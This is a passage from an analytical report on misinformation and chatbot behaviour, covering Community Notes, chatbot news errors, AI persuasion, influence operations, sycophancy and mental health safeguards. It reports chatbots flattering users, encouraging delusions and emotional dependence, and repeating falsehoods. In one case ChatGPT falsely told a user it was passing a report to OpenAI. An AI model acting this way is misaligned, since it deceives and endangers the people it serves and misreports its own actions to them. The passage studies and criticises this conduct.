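If only ten people had rated note B, in the same proportions, its score would be 0.6 × 10 ÷ 18.97, or 0.32, and X would not show it until it had 18 ratings. Requiring more ratings protects readers from notes that only a handful of friends have approved, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that met every requirement except the score. A third of them were rated well enough but by too few people, and many of those would never get more ratings because volunteers had stopped rating them within a day.

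### What notes achieve

People who see a note tend to believe it. In a survey experiment with Twitter users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the model made people about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In A/B tests on Twitter, users who saw notes were less likely to reshare the posts. Laprevotte cites later estimates that notes reduce resharing by 45% to 62%, and a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate.

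Community Notes have a much smaller effect on misinformation as a whole than on the posts that display them. One team found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts, but later found no effect on engagement with misinformation. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes this difference as curious, but the 61% applies only to posts that displayed a note. The later study covered the whole platform as Twitter introduced notes, when most misleading posts had none or got one late.

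On average, a Community Note on X appears 15 hours after the post, when the post has typically reached 80% of its audience, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). If reshares follow the same timing, a note that halves subsequent reshares prevents only about a tenth of all reshares (half of the remaining 20%).

Other measurements of the delay differ because they start at different points or because a few very slow notes raise the average. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes took a mean of 21.7 hours to qualify after a volunteer wrote them, but a median of 6.2. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that misleading posts about health waited a median of 10.4 hours for someone to write a note, and that rating it took another 7.2. Faster rating could therefore remove less than half of the delay for those posts.

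Most notes never appear. In Laprevotte's data, which run from November 2025 to August 2026, X published 91,670 of 857,256 notes, or about 11%. Published notes can also disappear, because X keeps updating a note's score for two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes X displayed between 2022 and 2024 later disappeared.

Some of the rejected notes deserve to be rejected because they are wrong, badly sourced or argumentative. But the rule also hides accurate notes, especially on the most divisive subjects, such as national elections. It helps people on both sides trust the notes that appear, but it also means fewer notes appear where a falsehood would most help one side.

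The shortage of raters is getting worse. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes rose by 59% while ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), which implies that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. Since July 2025, X has let outside users submit notes written by AI, which adds more notes but not more people to rate them.

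Laprevotte proposes an additional rule: publish a note once the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind five notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. People whom X had asked to rate notes at random found them helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for the notes X actually published. Notes that both systems published appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner under the new rule, a small part of the total delay. A manipulator with one established account could block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%.

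### Meta's move away from fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under the old programme, partner organisations researched a claim and gave a verdict, and Meta could then label the post and show it to fewer people. A community note adds context without reducing the post's reach. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* (2026) says the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes.

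Notes have several advantages over professional fact-checks. The few fact-checking organisations can check only a small part of what billions of users post, and they are slow. During the 2022 US midterms, the median fact-check appeared four days after a false story first surfaced, according to a study that Laprevotte cites. Many people also distrust fact-checkers. In a survey that Wojcik and colleagues cite, about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. People of differing politics judged notes more trustworthy than bare labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers", probably because a note explains what is wrong. With notes, the company also doesn't have to decide what is true.

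The objections are mostly to replacing fact-checkers with notes, not to adding notes. Meta had asked its Oversight Board, a body it created to review its content decisions, which countries to leave out if it expanded notes abroad. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) found that notes could improve free expression and public debate if they were fast and numerous enough. But the Board had "serious doubts" that notes could meaningfully address harmful misinformation, given the delays, the small number published and their reliance on trustworthy news sources. It advised against introducing them in countries in crisis, in conflict or with a history of organised disinformation.

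The Board also questioned the single scale of viewpoints. In a country divided by religion, language and caste as well as politics, contributors might disagree about politics but share a prejudice against a minority. The software could then treat this as agreement between opposing sides and publish a misleading note about that minority.

The British riots of summer 2024 support the concern about speed. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* recounts that notes failed to stop false claims from fuelling the riots, and that the think tank Demos later found most users had never seen the notes. Several organisations therefore urged Meta to combine notes with fact-checking, for instance by fast-tracking notes from certified fact-checkers. That would restore some speed and expertise, but notes might lose the trust they gain from not depending on fact-checkers.

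The Board did not evaluate whether notes work better in the United States than the programme they replaced, and Meta gave it only confidential summary figures. In June 2026 Meta said it would consider the Board's criteria as it plans its expansion. It has kept its fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less money. The evidence from X gives platforms good reason to add notes but much less reason to drop a second source of corrections, because notes often arrive late or not at all.

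### How often chatbots get the news wrong

In the largest test of chatbots on current affairs, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which ran the study with the BBC, published it as EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

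| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Missing, misleading or incorrect sources | 31% |
| Major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts | 20% |

The 20% figure is the best guide to how often a reader would be seriously misinformed, because an answer could count toward the 45% just for crediting the wrong broadcaster. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other product, largely because of its sourcing. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and so have some interest in finding fault, but their journalists were also well placed to recognise mistakes. The BBC's results had improved since an earlier study that year, and companies have since replaced the models, so the figures may overstate the errors of current products.

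More recent tests cover narrower subjects. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular chatbots on common falsehoods about voting machines and voter fraud. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently rejected these falsehoods. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. They therefore handled old conspiracy theories that journalists had refuted many times much better than new material that nobody had yet written about.

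### Why the errors persist

A language model learns a fact more reliably if it appears often in the training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, show mathematically why models get rare facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. News is an extreme case, because this morning's events are not in the training text at all.

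Chatbots answer questions about recent events by searching the web and summarising what they find, so an unreliable page such as the Ballot Brief can make their answers wrong. They can also make mistakes when summarising a reliable source, for instance by mixing two reports or treating satire as fact.

Chatbots could avoid many errors by answering "I don't know" when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing, so developers who choose models by their scores end up with ones that guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose an average of 2.2 points (0.2 − 0.8 × 3), and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above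 75%.

OpenAI tested two of its models on short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer about half the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model did slightly better on the usual measure, the share of correct answers, but gave nearly three times as many false ones.

NewsGuard found that pressure to answer affects how chatbots handle news. In August 2024, ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news stories and repeated the falsehood 18% of the time. A year later, they declined none and repeated the falsehood 35% of the time. Some of the questions were deliberately leading or malicious, so ordinary users would see lower rates. The chatbots had gained web search in the meantime, which let them answer more questions but also exposed them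 to more unreliable pages.

The BBC/EBU guide to chatbots' errors lists both an over-confident tone and refusing to answer legitimate news questions as faults, so safety teams cannot solve the problem just by making chatbots more cautious. But they can change the tests, and a company can find and count false answers before it releases a model, which it cannot do with the harm from a feed.

### Can chatbots talk people out of false beliefs?

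Chatbots can also correct beliefs that people already hold. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while a control group discussed a neutral topic. Three rounds of conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims made by the model as true and the other as misleading.

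The chatbot worked much better than most attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs. This is probably because it could answer each person's own evidence, which a general fact-check or a note under a post cannot do. But the participants had agreed to take part, and the researchers had set the chatbot's goal. A believer who opens an ordinary chatbot may instead ask for help proving the theory, and the chatbot may agree with them, as described earlier.

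Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it, and OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

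Accuracy and persuasion do not always go together. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. This trade-off appeared both when the researchers trained models to persuade and when they instructed the models to fill their arguments with information. When told to concentrate on information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions.

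One explanation is that a model asked for many facts soon runs out of good ones. People seem to be convinced partly by how many facts they hear, and they cannot check those facts during a conversation. There is plenty of evidence against a conspiracy theory, so a model arguing against one could be both accurate and persuasive. On a contested policy, it may have to use less accurate claims. A developer that rewards a model for changing people's minds would therefore need to reward accuracy separately.

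### When propagandists are the customers

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion" by people who hide who they are or what they want. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* announced that the company had banned the accounts behind two more such operations, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rates these operations from 1 to 6 for impact, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian one a 5 and the Iranian one a 4, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

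The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America with an invented director, Mia Clark, and hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for. It mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia, it circulated a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny this.

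Most of this did not depend on AI. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and fake material made up a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those reports helped OpenAI catch them. But the operators also claimed credit in the reports for events the group had not caused, so OpenAI had to look for outside evidence of what the campaign had achieved.

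AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the US-Iran conflict and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that such a group would have struggled far more to write convincing English a few years ago. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the social media comments the operators generated in bulk drew few likes or replies.

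The ban took away a useful tool, but only after the campaign had run for more than a year. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI already blocks access from Russia, but the Russian group got around this with software that hides a user's location. Banned operators can open new accounts or switch to another company's model, and OpenAI has no control over the articles they have already placed. Its investigators' most lasting contribution may be publishing their findings, which lets editors remove articles and governments look for the people responsible.

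During the 2026 US midterms, much of the AI-made political material came from the campaigns themselves. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 advertisements made with AI, worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. The project considers this figure too low because AI is hard to detect. According to Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026), most of the advertisements came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. The spending total doesn't measure how many voters the advertisements deceived or persuaded.

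A company can ban a foreign group for hiding its identity, but a candidate who openly pays for a misleading video is a harder case. The company could refuse to create realistic images of real politicians doing things they never did. That would prevent some deception but also block some satire, and campaigns could still use a competitor with looser rules. Shortly before the vote, the Brennan Center found that chatbots were still producing fake election images, so some companies had not taken even the steps within their control.

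## Repairing a chatbot that flatters and fosters dependence

A company can control its chatbot's flattery more directly than what propagandists publish or whom its users follow, because the company's training produces the flattery. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs have tried to train it out. They have also tried to make chatbots respond better to people in distress and to discourage emotional dependence, which has proved harder.

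### How training rewards agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people comparing two answers slightly prefer the one that agrees with them. When a developer turns these comparisons into a reward signal, reinforcement learning can amplify that preference until the chatbot habitually agrees with users.

Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. A common method gives every answer a score, chosen so that the scores reproduce people's choices:

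probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

For a 55% preference, the agreeable answer has to score 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards higher scores, while a penalty discourages it from moving far from the model it started as. If training continues until the two balance, the result is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(difference in score ÷ strength of the penalty)

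If the penalty strength is 0.1 and the model initially agreed half the time, its odds of agreeing rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4 to 1, so it now agrees 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and other reward signals, such as one for accuracy, can make the model agree less.

Early evidence supported this account. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models trained on people's preferences often favoured well-written answers that confirmed a misconception over accurate ones. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since tested the account in more detail in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They looked for pressure to agree in people's comparisons of answers, in the written criteria that automated judges apply, and in the personal information that a chatbot receives. They counted agreement as sycophantic only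 when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

The table shows what they found in three collections of human comparisons that researchers use to study or train chatbots. The last column covers only cases where the user made a mistaken claim about morals or a relationship.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference (points) | Difference when the user was wrong about morals or a relationship |
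|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers playing the user) | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable, since it was often strongest where the user was right. The large exception was in Chatbot Arena, where real users strongly preferred agreement in personal disputes of the kind Cheng and colleagues studied. The Meta team suggests recruiting a wider range of judges and checking that the data favor answers that correct users when they need it. The team did not train models on these comparisons, so it cannot say how much flattery each dataset would cause.

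Developers also use language models to grade answers against written criteria. The Meta team had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the team trained one copy of a small model with criteria emphasising the value and another with criteria emphasising its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the copies trained towards the values and 36.9% in those trained towards the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps.

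Three points is a small effect, and the team deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows how a company could train a model to flatter while asking only for kindness.

Personal information had the largest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. Every model became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The team suggests that a chatbot should not always use a stored profile, especially when the user may need correcting.

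Even without a profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%, depending on the model. Every model received the same messages, so a difference that large must come from how companies build their models, which is good evidence that a developer can avoid most of this behaviour. The models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed least open to disagreement (34%, compared with 14% for the most open). However, the users were invented, and each sent only one message.

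### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

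Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about what happened next for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. Engineers had made many versions of the update and tried the best few on some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

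OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Staff opened a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the problem. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new model had to pass, even though its Model Spec prohibited flattery and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Managers had to weigh good scores and a successful A/B test against the impressions of a few experienced colleagues, and chose to launch.

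OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. One asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other answers were more dangerous, including one listed by Georgetown Law in which ChatGPT supported a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Its engineers changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

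The speed of this repair counts in favour of company teams. Facebook took about two years to correct even part of its 2018 ranking change. Only OpenAI could have restored the earlier version for everyone within days, and it published a fairly frank account of its mistake. But the flattery was easy to notice, and OpenAI acted only after a public outcry, though its own testers had already raised the problem.

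### The version OpenAI went back to

The earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing mysteries of the universe. After withdrawing HH, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG anyway because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

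In May 2025, after the rollback, Allan Brooks developed delusions that ChatGPT encouraged for nearly a month. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later read more than a million words of Brooks's conversations. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

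OpenAI therefore had at least some of the tools to detect such conversations before it used them to do so. In early 2025 its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

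OpenAI promised to block launches over such behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test new models for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That should help with flattery that soon becomes irritating, as HH's did. It would help less with somebody like Brooks, who might have reported being very satisfied for weeks.

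### Teaching ChatGPT to recognise distress

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less flattering, and OpenAI said it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. In October the company released another update after working with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal responses or rated the model's responses. OpenAI also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

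OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users these changes concern and how well the changes worked. The table converts its percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had at the time. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5.

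| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% (560,000) | 0.15% (1.2 million) | 0.15% (1.2 million) |
| Fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in poor responses to hard cases, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good responses in automated tests, before and after | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

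ChatGPT had passed one billion weekly users by September 2026. At one billion, the same shares would mean 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with heightened attachment. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many would have had symptoms without it. Some people are also counted in more than one group.

Rare conditions are also hard to count. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that software finds all 7 but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag 17 people, 10 of them by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially. The software could also undercount by missing people who hide their symptoms. Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15%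 of people are prone to delusional thinking.

The automated scores probably overstate the new model's performance, because OpenAI used its own detailed guides to good and bad responses both to train the model and to score it. The clinicians' ratings are stronger evidence but less favorable. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable, so no model could satisfy all of them. None of the figures measures whether users felt better or sought help as a result.

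Outside researchers found a similar improvement. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the psychiatrists' lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to each condition. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 significantly better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

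A wider test by Common Sense Media (2025) was less encouraging. It found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had all improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. Unlike a teenager who says she wants to die, one who mentions over several days that she has stopped sleeping and hears her name in songs may never send a message that looks alarming by itself.

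### Longer conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and Vasan found that GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. The gap was serious because the reported delusions developed over weeks. In October, OpenAI said its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

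In May 2026 OpenAI introduced a further remedy, "safety summaries". A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can consult them for a limited time if a serious concern arises. For example, a question about medicine doses may look harmless unless the chatbot has a note that the user spoke of suicide the day before. Memory features can therefore make a chatbot more careful as well as more agreeable, depending on what the developer stores and how it trains the model to use it.

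According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), the changes improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39%. These tests were presumably harder than those of the previous October, since a rate already above 95% could not rise by half. The announcement does not give the rates themselves, so readers cannot tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

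The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not delusions or emotional dependence, where a pattern over time matters at least as much. People also review some conversations, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

### ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. It is the ordinary chatbot with extra instructions, filters and settings. Users get this version if they give an age in that range or if OpenAI's software judges them to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised break reminders, a study mode that guides pupils through their homework, and more alerts for parents who link their account to their child's. The chatbot was not supposed to use romantic language, encourage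 emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings.

Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, and did so again after the launch. In October it concluded, in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" and that OpenAI should keep teenagers off it. The tests used more than 4,000 prompts. Testers posing as 13-year-olds sent 201 mental health prompts that psychiatrists had chosen in advance as serious enough to need a referral to outside help.

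| Response to the 201 serious prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Gave a hotline, a named kind of professional or another medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Referred to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked the teenager a question | nearly all | 13% |

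The questions ChatGPT stopped asking may matter most, because many had checked whether the teenager was in immediate danger. The share of responses about depression that named a hotline also fell, from 63% to 3%. But ChatGPT named a hotline far more often than before when teenagers discussed drugs, and the clinicians thought much of its advice was sound. It generally refused to give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting, and it refused explicit romantic and sexual role-play.

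*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings, saying its own larger data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period. Both claims could be true. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 questions about attention deficit disorder that did not call for any. More referrals like these would raise the total without helping anyone in danger. The Institute's before-and-after comparison also has a weakness, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. That would make it hard to blame the teen version for the worse responses, but teenagers would still have received them.

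The dispute over parental alerts is harder to settle. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Accounts that testers had used for weeks did produce a few, and the Institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager says. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. This could explain the pattern, since the older accounts had been linked for longer. But it does not explain every missing alert, because the Institute found that some of the accounts that produced none had been linked for more than three hours.

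OpenAI's system for estimating age also failed the Institute's test. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. In these prompts, they talked about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its answers but never switched them to the teen version. OpenAI says the system deliberately looks for several signals, may need two weeks, and applies weaker protections in the meantime. A child who lies about their age at registration could spend up to two weeks without the full safeguards even if the system works as designed.

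The two sides' dispute over homework is mostly about the aim. ChatGPT often reminded pupils about study mode and then completed the assignment anyway, and pupils could leave study mode during hours a parent had set. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was deliberate, which would not reassure a parent who expected study mode to stay on during those hours.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates. That would give it a reason to be lenient, but its rating was still "unacceptable." The rating reflects both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so it does not mean that ChatGPT usually gives dangerous answers. The tests support the narrower criticism that ChatGPT mostly refuses to help teenagers hurt themselves but does not reliably direct them to someone who can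 help.

### How other labs train and test

Anthropic has worked on the situations in which people most want to hear that they are right. In 2026 it analysed conversations from about 639,000 users to learn what personal guidance they sought from Claude, and it created training data on relationship advice. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving such advice, and that it also improved in other areas. The wider improvement is encouraging because a company cannot write training examples for every subject. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so the new data may not explain all of the improvement.

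Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, in tests, its three newest models responded appropriately at least 98.6% of the time to single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. Its models did worse in longer conversations, as OpenAI's did. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The newer models also scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions.

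These scores can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company wrote its own test and decided what counted as a good answer. The Meta team's experiment allows a fairer comparison because it gave every model the same messages. The Claude models had some of the lowest rates of inappropriate agreement, and Meta has no obvious reason to favour a competitor.

A chatbot that does well in one area may still do badly in another. Common Sense Media (2026) found Grok unsafe for teenagers because it was poor at identifying users under 18, had weak safeguards and often produced sexual and violent material. Yet Grok had just done very well in a test of political even-handedness.

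### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic published that test in November 2025. It uses thousands of prompts on hundreds of political positions and checks whether a model gives opposing sides equally thorough and helpful answers. The scores below come from Fortune (2025) and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), which differ by one point on Claude Sonnet 4.5's score.

| Model | Even-handedness |
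|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94–95% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic trains Claude to have character traits that help it stay even-handed, according to *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Two competitors scored higher than Claude on the company's test of even-handedness, so the results do not look self-serving. But Claude graded the answers. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, and the results differed most for Llama 4. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts evasion as bias.

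OpenAI ran its own test and said in October 2025 that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models, Axios reports. The companies also had a commercial reason to reduce such bias, because the Trump administration had introduced bias rules for AI systems that the government buys.

A chatbot could treat both sides equally by flattering each in turn. Anthropic's test partly guards against this by also scoring whether answers engage with opposing perspectives. But a chatbot that gives strangers even-handed answers may not do the same for users whose political views it has stored. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's experiment, stored political views changed ChatGPT's answers.

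### Why dependence is harder to train away

Training has reduced open flattery and made chatbots much better at answering people who say plainly that they are in danger, according to evidence from clinicians and outside testers as well as the companies. The evidence on emotional dependence is much weaker. OpenAI reported 80% fewer poor responses in this area, but that figure describes the model's replies, judged by the company's own rules, and the independent tests found problems with emotional dependence.

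The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about friendship and similar subjects before and after the launch of the teen version, and most of the answers barely changed. When testers said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the risk came from another person, but rarely when it came from the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one.

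Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions in which testers kept starting new conversations. The reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation rather than the total time a person spends with the chatbot, which OpenAI could change fairly easily.

Reinforcement learning rewards individual replies, but dependence builds up over many of them. A kind answer to a lonely person at midnight may be the best possible reply, and so may the one the next night, but someone grading either reply wouldn't see that the person had stopped calling friends. To detect that, a company has to follow people over time.

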